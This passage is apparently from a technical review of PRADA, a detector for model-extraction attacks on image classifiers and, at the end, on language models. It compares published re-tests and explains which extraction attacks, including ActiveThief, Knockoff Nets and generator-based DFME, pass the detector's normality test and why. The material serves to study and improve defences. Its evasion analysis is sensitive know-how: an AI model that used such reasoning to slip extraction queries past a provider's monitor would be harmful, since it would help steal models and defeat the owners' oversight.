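The normality test checks whether a client's queries are consistent with each other, not whether the images belong to the target's task. PRADA uses the target's labels to decide which images to compare, but it treats a picture of a dog labeled "stop sign" the same as a picture of a real stop sign.

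Juuti and colleagues designed the detector this way to avoid flagging customers whose images differ from the training data. On the sign classifier, they found that the distances for Belgian signs and random noise were closer to normal than those for German signs, which the target was built to classify. This showed, before anyone tried Knockoff Nets on PRADA, that off-task images could produce more normal distances than on-task ones.

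### What happened when PRADA was run on natural images

Atli and colleagues write that PRADA protects against specific attacks with synthetic queries but "does not generalize to other attacks", including Knockoff Nets. Their five-person team includes all four people who wrote the PRADA paper, so the concession comes from the people who developed the detector. However, they do not report testing PRADA on the ImageNet queries, so the statement is not a measured result.

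Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran PRADA on natural-image attacks in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*. In the extended version, *D-ADD*, Mei and colleagues also plot the distances for two of these attacks. One attacker sends Fashion-MNIST, small grey pictures of clothing, to an MNIST digit classifier. The other sends CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. In both cases, the histogram of the attacker's distances is hard to tell from a benign client's. $W$ is lower for the attacker, but the team calls the gap "subtle".

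The team then mixed CIFAR-10 images into the CIFAR-100 stream, so that 10%, 20% or 30% of the queries came from the target's own distribution. The results were similar, even though the stream now combined two sources.

The large-sample formula for $W$ helps explain this. Suppose 30% of the distances come from one normal distribution and 70% from another with the same spread. If their means are two standard deviations apart, $W$ is 0.99. At three standard deviations it is still 0.97, which passes at every threshold in the PRADA paper. The test would therefore detect a mixture of two natural sources only if their typical distances differed a great deal.

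Mei and colleagues also compared PRADA with three other detectors. One flags a query when the target's highest class probability is low. Another, which uses a score called energy, performed about as well, so the table below omits it. The third is their own detector, ADD, which takes a client's most recent queries and compares their features, as the target's inner layers compute them, with those of training images from the same class. The table gives the AUC, for which 0.5 is again no better than guessing:

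| Target | Benign queries | Attack queries | PRADA | Target's confidence | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.630 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | US postal digits, all 10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.348 | 0.819 | 0.981 |
| MNIST | US postal digits, 7 of 10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.569 | 0.818 | 0.978 |
| MNIST | US postal digits, 3 of 10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.969 | 0.816 | 0.976 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.500 | 0.599 | 1.000 |
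| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.418 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 photographs, 9 classes | CIFAR-100 | 0.913 | 0.774 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 photographs, 7 classes | CIFAR-100 | 0.694 | 0.772 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 photographs, 3 classes | CIFAR-100 | 0.975 | 0.768 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.855 | 0.768 | 0.979 |
| 17 kinds of flower | the same flowers | Indoor scenes | 0.975 | 0.844 | 1.000 |

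PRADA detects some natural-image attacks. It separated indoor scenes from flowers well, and it did better than the confidence check on that target and on CIFAR-100. In two rows, though, its AUC is below 0.5, meaning the attacker's queries usually looked more normal than the honest client's.

The first four rows show that the AUC depends heavily on the benign clients. The attacker always sends Fashion-MNIST to the same digit classifier and only the benign clients change, yet the AUC ranges from 0.35 to 0.97. The same happens with CIFAR-100 images sent to the CIFAR-10 classifier, where it ranges from 0.42 to 0.98. The AUC changes because some benign clients' distances look more normal than others'. A client who sends only three digits has fewer kinds of distance in the list, which probably brings $W$ closer to 1 and makes the attacker stand out. An owner can't choose customers to suit the detector.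 If some of them send all ten postal digits, a threshold low enough to accept them will let most of the Fashion-MNIST streams through.

ADD separated Fashion-MNIST from MNIST perfectly with a window of only eight queries, so the same queries contain clear evidence of the attack. The distances between queries don't capture it, because it lies in how the queries differ from the target's training data.

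These experiments are smaller than the original attack. The queries come from narrow datasets, and none used ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are also unusually alike, since both are subsets of the same collection of web images. This similarity may explain part of PRADA's failure there, but it doesn't explain the failure with clothing and digits.

### Comparing queries with the target's task

Atli and colleagues replaced the distance test with a classifier that judges each query separately. They trained it to distinguish the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. It caught 99% of the attack queries sent to the sign and eye-disease targets, 96% for CIFAR-10 and 93% for birds, and it accepted the same percentages of benign queries. On Caltech objects, which resemble ImageNet, it caught only 63% and wrongly flagged 44% of the benign queries. Dividing the queries between accounts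 doesn't help the attacker, because the classifier keeps no record of clients. *HODA* objects that the owner can't realistically train on the attacker's own image source. That objection is reasonable, although the detection rates barely changed when the attacker switched to OpenImages. A more serious problem is that the benign queries all came from the target's own dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how many users with photos of Belgian signs the classifier would reject.

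Atli and colleagues concede that their classifier also fails when the attacker has images from the target's own distribution, because it then has no difference to detect. They consider this limit inherent in every method that looks for out-of-distribution images. They also think such an attacker is realistic, because search engines and data vendors can supply unlabelled pictures for almost any task. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) is one paper that tests this case, running Knockoff Nets with a fifth of each dataset set aside for the attacker.

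Mei and colleagues dispute how much this matters. They assume that benign queries resemble the training data more than malicious ones do, and argue that someone with enough images from the target's distribution could train a comparable model without extraction. This is true if the images are labeled. A clinic with thousands of ungraded retinal scans would have to pay specialists to grade them, so a target model that grades them for a fraction of a cent each is worth copying. The clinic's queries would look like those of any other clinic, both to PRADA and to a detector that uses knowledge of the task.

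## ActiveThief: an attack paper re-runs the detector

Most of Knockoff Nets' success comes from photographs picked at random. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) also queried with public photographs in *ActiveThief*, but they used the partly trained substitute to select which ones to send next. They then ran PRADA on these queries and on Papernot's attack. Atli and colleagues had not reported PRADA results for natural images.

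### Letting the substitute choose

The attack borrows from active learning, a set of methods for training a model on few labels by picking the most informative examples. The attacker has 120,000 small ImageNet photographs without their category names and sets 20,000 of them aside for validation. With a budget of 30,000 queries, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker sends 6,000 random photographs to get labels for checking the substitute, and another 3,000 for training its first version.
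2. The substitute predicts class probabilities for every training photograph not yet sent. This uses no queries.
3. A selection rule picks 2,100 of these photographs. The attacker sends them to the target and retrains the substitute from scratch on all the labels so far.
4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps until there have been ten rounds.

Pal and colleagues tried several selection rules. One, called K-center, looks for variety. It picks the photograph whose predicted probabilities are furthest from those of any photograph $s$ already chosen:

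$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \min_s\ \|F'(x) - F'(s)\|^2$$

K-center uses a minimum distance, as PRADA does, but between predictions instead of pixels. Another rule, DFAL, selects photographs near a class boundary, which are those that would need the least change before the substitute gave them a different label. The attacker sends only the original photographs, never the changed ones. The strategy that Pal and colleagues featured in the PRADA test combines the two rules. DFAL shortlists 30,000 photographs, and K-center picks 2,100 of them.

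The attack wasn't designed to avoid detection. An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), presented it as a way to save queries and did not list evading PRADA among its contributions.

### How selection could have changed the distances

Random photographs keep $W$ high because the attacker doesn't control their spacing. Selecting photographs gives the attacker some indirect control over it. Photographs near a boundary may share a visual trait, such as low contrast, which would shorten the distances between them. K-center may favour photographs from classes that the target rarely predicts. PRADA has few stored images to compare these with, so their minimum distances would tend to be long. The substitute also changes after every round, so each batch of 2,100 could have its own typical distance.

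The effect may be modest, though. The selection rules use the substitute's predictions, not the distances that PRADA measures, and they can only select from existing photographs. DFAL's shortlist also includes nearly a third of the available pool. If the attacker sends everything in the order above, the first 9,000 queries are random anyway.

### The result

PRADA raised an alarm on Papernot's attack for each of the three targets and never raised one on ActiveThief. Pal and colleagues report similar results for the other selection rules. One of the co-authors, Shukla (2020), in *Model Extraction and Active Learning*, adds a fourth target, a classifier of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The agreement figures are for 30,000 queries, with the target returning only labels:

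| Target | Papernot's attack, queries until alarm | ActiveThief, alarm within 30,000 queries | Agreement, selected photographs | Agreement, random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 210 | none | 98.18% | 97.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 380 | none | 78.36% | 76.82% |
| GTSRB | 710 | none | 86.71% | 83.84% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 491 | none | 83.38% | 71.57% |

On three of the four targets, selection improved agreement by less than 3 percentage points. An attacker who worried that selection might make the queries easier to detect could skip it on those targets and lose little agreement.

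ActiveThief also produced more transferable adversarial examples than Papernot's attack, even when no detector interrupted either one. With about 10,000 queries each, ActiveThief's non-targeted transferability was 53% versus 40% on digits and 93% versus 85% on traffic signs. The two attacks were nearly equal on CIFAR-10.

Shukla points out that MLCapsule, a design for running a provider's model on the customer's own machine inside protected hardware, relies on PRADA to prevent extraction. ActiveThief should therefore be able to copy models deployed that way.

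### A different version of PRADA

The detector in this experiment was not quite the one that Juuti and colleagues described. In the supplement, Pal and colleagues give a shorter definition, and Shukla's thesis gives a third version under the name "Simplified PRADA":

| | Juuti and colleagues | ActiveThief supplement | Shukla's thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images compared with a new query | growing set for its class | all earlier queries in its class | all earlier queries in its class |
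| Distance for the first query in a class | none | 0 | none |
| Distances over three standard deviations from the mean | removed | kept | kept |
| First test | after more than 100 distances | not specified | after more than 100 distances |

Pal and colleagues set the threshold $\delta$ to 0.9 for every target, while Juuti and colleagues found that 0.96 caused no false alarms on digits.

The lower threshold is the most serious problem for the claim of evasion. An attack on the digit classifier with a $W$ of 0.93 would pass the re-test but trigger an alarm at the original threshold of 0.96. Selection could produce such a value in an extreme case. If the distances would be normal without selection, and selection kept only the longer half of them, the large-sample formula would give a $W$ of about 0.93. ActiveThief's selection is surely much weaker, and Pal and colleagues describe its distances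 as roughly normal throughout and support this with histograms. But they report only whether an alarm occurred, not the lowest $W$, so the experiment doesn't establish that ActiveThief would pass at the original threshold.

A threshold of 0.9 is reasonable for traffic signs because it lies between the thresholds that suit clients with and without car sequences. Juuti and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10. Judging by the thresholds in *HODA*, 0.9 could be too strict for that dataset early on and too lenient later.

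Keeping outliers probably made the test that ActiveThief passed somewhat harder, because extreme values usually lower $W$. Comparing each photograph with all earlier ones shouldn't have helped the attack either, because it only makes the minimum distances shrink faster as the stream goes on.

The zeros are more puzzling. Suppose Papernot's 430 seeds reach the sign classifier in random order. By the 101st query, the client has sent images from about 40 of the 43 classes, so about 40 of the 101 distances are zeros. If the other distances average three to four times their standard deviation, $W$ is around 0.85. PRADA would then have raised its alarm at the first test instead of at query 710. Either the seeds arrived sorted by class, or the code left these zeros out, as in Shukla's version. For ActiveThief, whether the zeros are included matters only early in the stream, because 43 zeros are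 0.14% of 30,000 distances.

Read literally, Shukla's pseudocode stores only the first query in each class, although the accompanying text says that PRADA compares a new query with all the earlier ones. If the code had worked that way, PRADA would rarely have compared a synthetic image with its parent and probably would not have caught Papernot's attack so quickly on digits. The error is therefore more likely to be in the write-up than in the code.

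None of these differences can explain the contrast between the two attacks, because both ran against the same detector at the same threshold. The detector stopped Papernot's attack after a few hundred queries but let 30,000 selected photographs through.

### The missing benign clients

Pal and colleagues did not report how their version of PRADA scored honest clients' queries, so it is unclear whether an owner could raise $\delta$ above 0.9, and perhaps catch ActiveThief, or would have to lower it. Mei and colleagues did include honest clients, but they tested other natural-image attacks.

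*Model Extraction Defense using Modified Variational Autoencoder*, a thesis by Gupta, another co-author, states that PRADA cannot block natural images from outside the target's task. ActiveThief tested PRADA at one threshold, 0.9, and without benign clients, so its results show only that PRADA didn't block these images at that threshold.

The VarDetect paper by Pal and colleagues does compare ActiveThief with benign clients, but it evaluates only VarDetect. A threshold of 0.5, which worked for traffic signs, also separated ActiveThief from benign clients on classifiers of clothing and house numbers. At a threshold of 1.0, VarDetect missed ActiveThief on signs and house numbers but still caught Papernot's attack. ActiveThief's natural photographs were thus the hardest queries to detect, even for a monitor with access to the target's training data.

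In the same paper, when VarDetect blocked ActiveThief on the clothing classifier, the stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 81% to 12%. Blocking Papernot's attack lowered it only from 85% to 76%. A likely reason is that Papernot's attacker starts with real pictures of clothing, which are useful for training even in small numbers, whereas a copy learns very little from a hundred or so unrelated photographs. Early detection would therefore be most useful against the kind of attack that PRADA has trouble detecting.

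### Papernot's attack, caught again

The re-test is also good evidence in PRADA's favour. The ActiveThief and PRADA papers share no authors, and Pal and colleagues had no interest in making the detector look effective. They still found that it catches Jacobian augmentation on CIFAR-10 as well as on the two original datasets. Shukla's result for Fashion-MNIST brings the number of datasets to four.

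The alarms came later than in the original experiments. Assuming that the attacker sends all the seeds first, the number of synthetic queries before each alarm was:

| Target | Experiment | Seeds | Alarm after | Synthetic queries before alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Juuti and colleagues | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| MNIST | Pal and colleagues | 150 | 210 | 60 |
| GTSRB | Juuti and colleagues | 430 | 430 | 0 |
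| GTSRB | Pal and colleagues | 430 | 710 | 280 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pal and colleagues | 150 | 380 | 230 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Shukla | 150 | 491 | 341 |

On digits, the lower threshold and the extra seeds are enough to explain the delay. The 150 seeds give 140 distances. If the synthetic distances are 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, as in the rough calculation for the original experiment, $W$ falls below 0.9 after about 65 synthetic images, compared with the 60 observed.

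This explanation fails for traffic signs, where Juuti and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.90 with the same number of seeds, and PRADA raised its alarm at query 430. The absence of a growing set is also an unlikely cause, because it mainly matters once a seed has produced a second variant that PRADA can compare with the first. On traffic signs, this begins only at query 861.

The choice of seeds may be the reason. If Pal and colleagues happened to draw fewer near-identical photographs of the same physical sign, $W$ would have started higher and taken longer to fall. The rough calculation used for digits gives about 180 synthetic queries for signs at a threshold of 0.9, which is closer to their 280 than to 0. The owner of a sign classifier may therefore not get an alarm as soon as synthetic queries begin.

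The calculation predicts an alarm after 65 synthetic queries, but the alarms took 230 on CIFAR-10 and 341 on Fashion-MNIST. The distances from the fixed step may lie closer to the natural average on these datasets, and a spike near the average lowers $W$ less. Both alarms also came in the attack's second round, when each seed had begun to produce a second variant. Storing every query may have slowed detection by letting PRADA compare these variants with each other.

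Even the slower alarms came early in the attack. Papernot's attacker planned to send 9,600 queries to each ten-class target and 13,760 to the sign classifier. PRADA raised its alarm after 2% to 5% of those queries.

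## Generator-made queries and later benchmarks on image classifiers

*DAWN* describes PRADA as a detector of synthetic queries, which is too broad. PRADA does catch Papernot's computed images and let ActiveThief's photographs through, but it also lets through images of random noise, which are entirely synthetic. Juuti and colleagues counted these images as benign and chose thresholds that let them pass.

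Noise can be enough to copy an image classifier. Pal and colleagues sent 100,000 uniformly random images to each of three targets. The copies were 69% accurate on traffic signs, 51% on house numbers and 25% on clothing. The traffic sign result is far better than the 0.2% agreement Juuti and colleagues got from Tramèr's attack, which also relies on random points. The two teams used different networks and training settings, and either could account for the gap. If an attacker can copy a model with noise alone, PRADA gives its owner little protection. Noise is, however, the easiest attack for VarDetect to detect. At a threshold of 1.5 on traffic signs, noise was the only one of the three attacks that still raised an alarm.

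*FDINet* describes PRADA as a detector designed for queries based on adversarial examples. According to the paper's overview of defences, PRADA stops attackers who perturb images but not those who use public photographs or a generator.

### A generator in place of seed images

In data-free extraction, the attacker starts without any images and trains a second network, the generator, to make every query. The best-known methods are DFME (short for data-free model extraction), MAZE and DFMS. The survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) describes how MAZE sends the generator's images to both the target and the substitute, then trains the substitute to reduce the difference between their answers. The generator, meanwhile, learns to increase that difference:

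$$\min_{F'}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_z\Big[d\big(F(G(z)),\, F'(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is a list of random numbers, $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from it, and $d$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. The generator searches for images that the substitute still gets wrong, and the substitute then trains on the target's outputs for them. The images don't need to be recognisable to a person.

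The attacker makes each image from fresh random numbers instead of altering an earlier query, so nothing fixes the distance between one image and the next. If the variety of the generator's output stays steady, the minimum distances should form a single hump and pass the test. They can pass even if all the images are nearly the same, because $W$ does not depend on the overall size of the distances. A change in variety partway through is riskier for the attacker. If the generator makes varied images at first and near-duplicates later, the distances form two groups, and $W$ falls if the groups are far enough apart.

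DFME and MAZE also send some queries that are small steps from earlier ones. To train the generator, the attacker has to know how $d$ changes when each pixel changes, but can't compute derivatives through a target whose internals are hidden. Both methods estimate them by sending slightly altered copies of an image $x$ and comparing the answers:

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial x} \approx \frac{n}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{d(x + \varepsilon u_i) - d(x)}{\varepsilon}\, u_i$$

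Each $u_i$ is a random vector of length 1, $n$ is the number of pixels, $m$ is the number of copies and $\varepsilon$ is a small step. Every copy lies exactly $\varepsilon$ from its original unless clipping changes the distance. The same regularity exposes Jacobian augmentation, which uses a much larger step. If half the recorded distances equalled $\varepsilon$ and the rest formed a narrow hump well above it, $W$ would be about 0.64. PRADA should therefore be able to detect such an attack if it sees the queries in the order the attacker sends them. But if the copies account for less than about a tenth of the distances, the outlier rule may delete those distances.

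DFMS avoids these copies. It works on targets that return only a label, and a tiny change to an image rarely changes its label, so the estimate above would usually be zero. The attacker instead uses the substitute's derivatives, which can be computed without querying the target. Whether a data-free attack contains the pattern PRADA tests for therefore depends on how the attacker trains the generator.

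### Images grown from noise

*ES Attack* (2020) directly tests PRADA on an attack that uses no natural images. The version tested, OPT-SYN, starts each image as Gaussian noise and adjusts the pixels until the substitute model gives a chosen answer, without using a generator network. PRADA detected none of the 300,000 images from the first five rounds of an attack on an MNIST classifier. Without any defence, the attack produced a copy with 92% accuracy.

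*ES Attack* attributes the result to distances between the images that were too small for PRADA to detect. This can't be the whole reason, because $W$ doesn't depend on the overall size of the distances. Small distances would affect the result only if the record also contained large ones, and that mixture would normally make an attack easier to detect. More likely, the distances were all of one kind, since every image began as a fresh draw of the same noise and went through the same procedure.

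The account of this test gives no detection threshold and no score for honest clients, so readers can't tell how far the attack was from raising an alarm. The record also contained 60 times the 5,000 values for which the usual Shapiro-Wilk approximation was designed.

The same paper calls PRADA too slow for a commercial service. By the time it had stored 300,000 images spread evenly over ten classes, the detector would have made about 4.5 billion comparisons. In *HODA*'s tests on CIFAR-10 clients with 500 queries, PRADA took 0.47 seconds on average, compared with 0.01 seconds for VarDetect. PRADA kept an average of 471 of the 500 images, so its growing set saved little memory or computation in those tests.

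Gong, Chen and colleagues state in *INVERSENET* that another attack with computed images evades PRADA. The attacker first sends public photographs to the target, then trains a network to run the target backwards, from a class label to a typical image of that class. This gives only one image per class, so the attacker varies the confidence value fed to the network and crops, rotates or blurs the resulting images, or adds noise to them. Many of the later queries are therefore altered copies of a few images. These copies need not produce a spike in the distribution of distances that PRADA tests, because cropping or rotating an image can move it a long way in pixel distance, by an amount that depends on the picture.

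### The FDINet benchmark

The broadest published test of PRADA is the one in *FDINet*, which covers six attacks on four classifiers:

- CIFAR-10 photographs
- German traffic signs
- celebrity faces, classified by gender
- skin lesions, classified by disease

All the images were 32 by 32 pixels. Each attack supplied 50,000 queries, which the detectors received in batches of 50 or 500. The team adjusted PRADA's threshold for each target to keep false alarms low on a validation set.

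The zeros that PRADA scored in batches of 50 reveal something about the set-up. If the detector had kept its record from one batch to the next, it could have started testing by the fourth batch or so. It must have started afresh each time, which makes each batch equivalent to a new client. The results for batches of 500 are more informative:

| Target | $\delta$ | False positive rate, per batch | Papernot | T-RND | Knockoff Nets | ActiveThief | DFME | DaST |
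|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 36% | 100% | 100% | 28% | 39% | 30% | 19% |
| Traffic signs | 0.93 | 9% | 97% | 97% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 16% |
| Faces | 0.95 | 6% | 100% | 100% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| Skin lesions | 0.91 | 1% | 98% | 98% | 28% | 26% | 23% | 34% |

DaST is another data-free attack with a generator. (For DaST on CIFAR-10, the paper lists a false positive rate of 0%, but it gives 36% for the other five attacks at the same threshold, so the zero is probably a misprint.)

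PRADA still caught nearly every batch from the two attacks that perturb images. This extends its earlier success against Papernot's attack to faces and skin lesions, and to much larger networks than the original ones. It also agrees with the original experiments on traffic signs, where PRADA missed T-RND at a threshold of 0.90 but caught it at 0.94.

The other four columns have to be compared with the false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, PRADA flagged 28% to 39% of the batches from Knockoff Nets, ActiveThief and DFME, but it also flagged 36% of the honest ones. Each rate comes from about 100 batches, so differences of this size could be chance, and PRADA did no better there than flagging batches at random. On traffic signs, it flagged honest clients more often than three of these four attacks. The Knockoff Nets attacker there sent pictures of Chinese traffic signs from the TSRD dataset. The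 distances between these pictures may be closer to a normal distribution than those between German signs, as Juuti and colleagues had found for Belgian ones.

Skin lesions are the exception. PRADA flagged 23% to 34% of batches from the photograph and generator attacks, compared with 1% of honest batches. If batches were independent, ten batches would raise at least one alarm about 93% of the time for DFME and 10% of the time for an honest client. The owner of this classifier could therefore get some protection by restarting the record every 500 queries and blocking a client only after several alarms. The same policy would mostly block honest clients on traffic signs.

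DFME is also the most serious threat to a model's owner among the attacks that begin without images. Its copy of the traffic-sign classifier had the correct class among its top three choices for 93% of test images, compared with 40% for DaST's copy and 27% for Papernot's. On all four targets, DFME scored higher than both attacks that PRADA caught reliably.

The benchmark may understate how well PRADA would detect a live DFME attack. *FDINet* describes the queries for this attack as images made by a generative model, which may leave out the altered copies used to estimate derivatives. It also describes an attacker who picks queries from the set at random. With 500 picked from 50,000, a given copy's original would be in the same batch only about 1% of the time. Random selection affects Papernot's attack less because all 50,000 images descend from a small number of seeds, so any 500 include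 many close relatives.

The much higher detection rate that Schwarzer and colleagues reported for generator-made images isn't comparable, because their test can't have followed PRADA's usual rules.

### What other detectors found in the same queries

The DFME and DaST batches that PRADA missed contained evidence of an attack. *FDINet* also tested SEAT, a detector that looks for queries that are unusually similar to one another. SEAT compares queries using an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of features. In batches of 500, SEAT caught 75% to 89% of DFME and 77% to 90% of DaST, with false positive rates of at most 4%. It did worse than PRADA on the two perturbation attacks, catching 69% to 91%.

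Like PRADA, SEAT compares a client's queries with each other, so its success shows that a stateful detector can catch generator-made images without defining what an ordinary image looks like. PRADA may miss the evidence because it measures pixels instead of features, or because $W$ discards the size of the distances. SEAT would flag a generator whose images are all unusually close together, while PRADA would treat them as normal. The benchmark doesn't separate these explanations. An owner could test the second by using the distances PRADA already records to check whether a client's average minimum distance is far outside the range for honest clients.

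Generator-made queries can also be detected from single images. In *SAME*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a network to reconstruct partly hidden images from the target's training data. Their detector scores each query by its reconstruction error and by how much the predicted class probabilities change. On CIFAR-10, with 6,000 queries, its AUC was 0.976 for DFME and 0.809 for Papernot's attack, the reverse of PRADA's pattern. The network reconstructs a perturbed photograph fairly well because it is still close to a natural one, but it has never learned to reconstruct the generator's patterns. The paper's comparison did not include PRADA.

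The detector proposed in *FDINet* caught at least 97% of the generator-made batches, even when each batch had only 50 queries. Its results on photographs are less comparable with PRADA's because the team trained it on auxiliary pictures that mostly came from the same collections as the attacker's, whereas PRADA had no such data. The fourth monitor in the benchmark, Extraction Monitor, is the method of Kesarwani and colleagues, which estimates how much a client has learned. It gave high scores to honest clients and low scores to DFME and DaST. These scores aren't detection rates, so they can't be compared with PRADA's figures.

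### Why the re-tests disagree

*HODA* ran PRADA on Papernot's attack and Knockoff Nets as well as on T-RND. Its results for CIFAR-10 can be compared with those from *FDINet*, because both papers include clients with 500 queries and use almost the same threshold:

| Paper | Target | Attack | Queries per client or batch | $\delta$ | False positive rate | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HODA* | CIFAR-10 | Papernot | 100 | 0.818 | 0.01% | 0% |
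| *HODA* | CIFAR-10 | Papernot | 500 | 0.973 | 0.05% | 96.7% |
| *FDINet* | CIFAR-10 | Papernot | 500 | 0.97 | 36% | 100% |
| *HODA* | CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets, CIFAR-100 images | 500 | 0.973 | 0.05% | 4.4% |
| *HODA* | CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets, TinyImageNet images | 500 | 0.973 | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| *FDINet* | CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets, CINIC-10 images | 500 | 0.97 | 36% | 28% |
| *HODA* | CIFAR-100 | Papernot | 500 | 0.550 | 0.01% | 0% |
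| *HODA* | CIFAR-100 | Papernot | 1,000 | 0.953 | 0.03% | 67.3% |
| *HODA* | CIFAR-100 | Knockoff Nets, both collections | 1,000 | 0.953 | 0.03% | 0% |
| *ES Attack* | MNIST | OPT-SYN | 300,000 in total | – | – | 0% |

The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 is about 700 times higher in *FDINet* than in *HODA*, although the slightly lower threshold in *FDINet* should cause fewer false alarms. One possible cause is the timing of the test, because an honest client's $W$ can be much lower early in a stream. PRADA was designed to test after every query, but a detector that computes $W$ only at the end of the stream avoids the early tests. If the official code tested after every query and *HODA* tested only at the end, the gap would be much less surprising. The target models also differed in accuracy (88% in *FDINet* and 94% in *HODA*), and each wrong label makes PRADA compare an image with images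 of something else.

Different thresholds can't explain all the results for photographs. In *HODA*, the AUC for CIFAR-100 images sent to the CIFAR-10 classifier was 0.857 with 500 queries, so attackers usually had less normal distances than honest clients. With that much separation, a threshold that flags 36% of honest clients should flag well over half of the attackers, but in *FDINet* it flagged 28% of them. The choice of photographs is a plausible reason. The attacker in *FDINet* used CINIC-10, which overlaps with CIFAR-10, so PRADA was comparing two streams of much the same pictures.

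The remaining *HODA* results show that a longer stream doesn't always improve detection either. When the attacker sent CIFAR-10 images to the CIFAR-100 classifier, the AUC fell from 0.319 with 500 queries to 0.126 with 1,000, meaning that the attacker's distances looked more normal than the honest client's in 87% of comparisons. An honest client with 500 queries has only about five images in each of the 100 classes, which makes its minimum distances irregular. An attacker sending images of only ten kinds of object probably receives fewer different labels, so each new image has more earlier images with the same label to be compared with.

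Mei and colleagues found the opposite order for these two pairings, with a much higher AUC on the CIFAR-100 target. AUC doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the choice of $\delta$ can't explain the difference, which may come from the length of the streams, the labels or the implementation. In *HODA*, the AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.541 to 0.857 when the stream grew from 100 to 500 queries, so length alone can produce a large difference. Zobal (2026), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Query Probing*, implemented PRADA, ADD and a monitor based on image fingerprints and tested them against an attack modelled on Knockoff Nets. The results don't settle what caused the difference, but Zobal concluded that no single monitor works in every attack scenario.

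Pixel scaling is a less obvious source of disagreement. It leaves $W$ unchanged for a given set of images, but it can change the attack. A step of 0.1 is a tenth of the brightness range on a scale from 0 to 1, but a twentieth on a scale from −1 to 1. Many image classifiers divide pixels by their standard deviation. If that deviation is about a quarter of the brightness range, a step of 0.1 changes each pixel by 2.5% of the range. A re-test that copies Papernot's step size but not its pixel scale therefore runs a weaker attack. The smaller step probably also makes detection easier, because the spike moves further below the distances between natural images.

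## Text queries to language models

Sentences have no pixels to subtract, so a version of PRADA for text measures distances between embeddings, which a network called a sentence encoder computes from the queries. Liu, Guo and Dong tested PRADA this way in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (June 2026). They scaled every embedding to a length of 1, so the distance between two queries $u$ and $v$ depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

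$$\|u - v\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

Identical sentences are 0 apart. Two sentences whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 apart, and two with a cosine similarity of 0 are 1.41 apart.

### What changes when the queries are sentences

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by 0.1, but words have to be replaced whole. Each replacement moves the sentence's embedding by an amount that depends on the other words and on an encoder the attacker doesn't control. Text therefore has no close equivalent of the fixed step that makes Jacobian augmentation detectable. Attackers usually send whole passages from a public source or questions that another model has written, so the nearest parallel among the image attacks is Knockoff Nets, which PRADA mostly misses.

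The detector can group queries to a sentiment classifier by predicted class, but a chat model answers in free text and provides no class. For a chat model, the detector has to either compare each query with all earlier ones or form groups by clustering the embeddings. Comparing with all earlier queries takes more computation and makes the minimum distances shorter.

The distances between honest users' queries are also harder to fit with a normal distribution, because users repeat their own prompts and each other's. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* gives the examples of hundreds of students asking about the same problems before a homework deadline and company scripts sending templated prompts from several accounts. Repeated prompts add zeros and near-zeros to PRADA's list of distances. Suppose a fifth of a customer's distances are zero and the rest are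 normally distributed, with an average four times their standard deviation. The large-sample formula gives a $W$ of about 0.88, which would raise an alarm at the thresholds Juuti and colleagues used for digits.

An attacker has reason to avoid such repetition, because a duplicate prompt costs money and adds little to the substitute model's training. An attacker who removes duplicates before querying could score a higher $W$ than the customer, much as public photographs can score higher than a car's pictures of road signs.

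### Fourteen pairs of attackers and customers

Liu, Guo and Dong paired queries from four extraction methods with benign queries for a similar task:

- One method generates medical questions to extract a language model's knowledge of medicine. The benign queries are medical questions from the WildChat log.
- Model Leeching wraps questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, in an extraction template. The benign queries are SQuAD questions without the template.
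- MeaeQ builds its queries from Wikipedia text. The benign queries come from four datasets for text classifiers, made up of hate speech, news stories, sentences from film reviews and complete film reviews.
- The BERT-API attack also starts from Wikipedia, in one version with random words and in another with sentences. The benign queries come from four datasets: film-review sentences, sentence pairs, SQuAD questions and yes/no questions.

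This makes fourteen pairs, because each version of the BERT-API attack is compared with all four of its benign datasets. In ten of the pairs, the task is to choose a label, such as positive or negative, so most of the evidence concerns text classifiers, not chat models. The comparison used only the text of the queries, even where a real target would have returned a class for each query.

### The original protocol on text

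Liu, Guo and Dong first followed the original PRADA as closely as they could in its scoring and its unit of decision, which is the stream of queries from one user. This version raised alarms on 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attacker streams, so an alarm was no evidence of an attack. If 1% of users are attackers, a user who sets off an alarm still has about a 1% chance of being one.

The high false positive rate suggests that the threshold didn't suit text. Under the calibration rule that Juuti and colleagues propose, few honest clients should fall below $\delta$ after the training period. A lower threshold would have removed many of the false alarms, but the two published rates are for a single threshold, so we can't tell from them how many attackers a lower one would still have caught.

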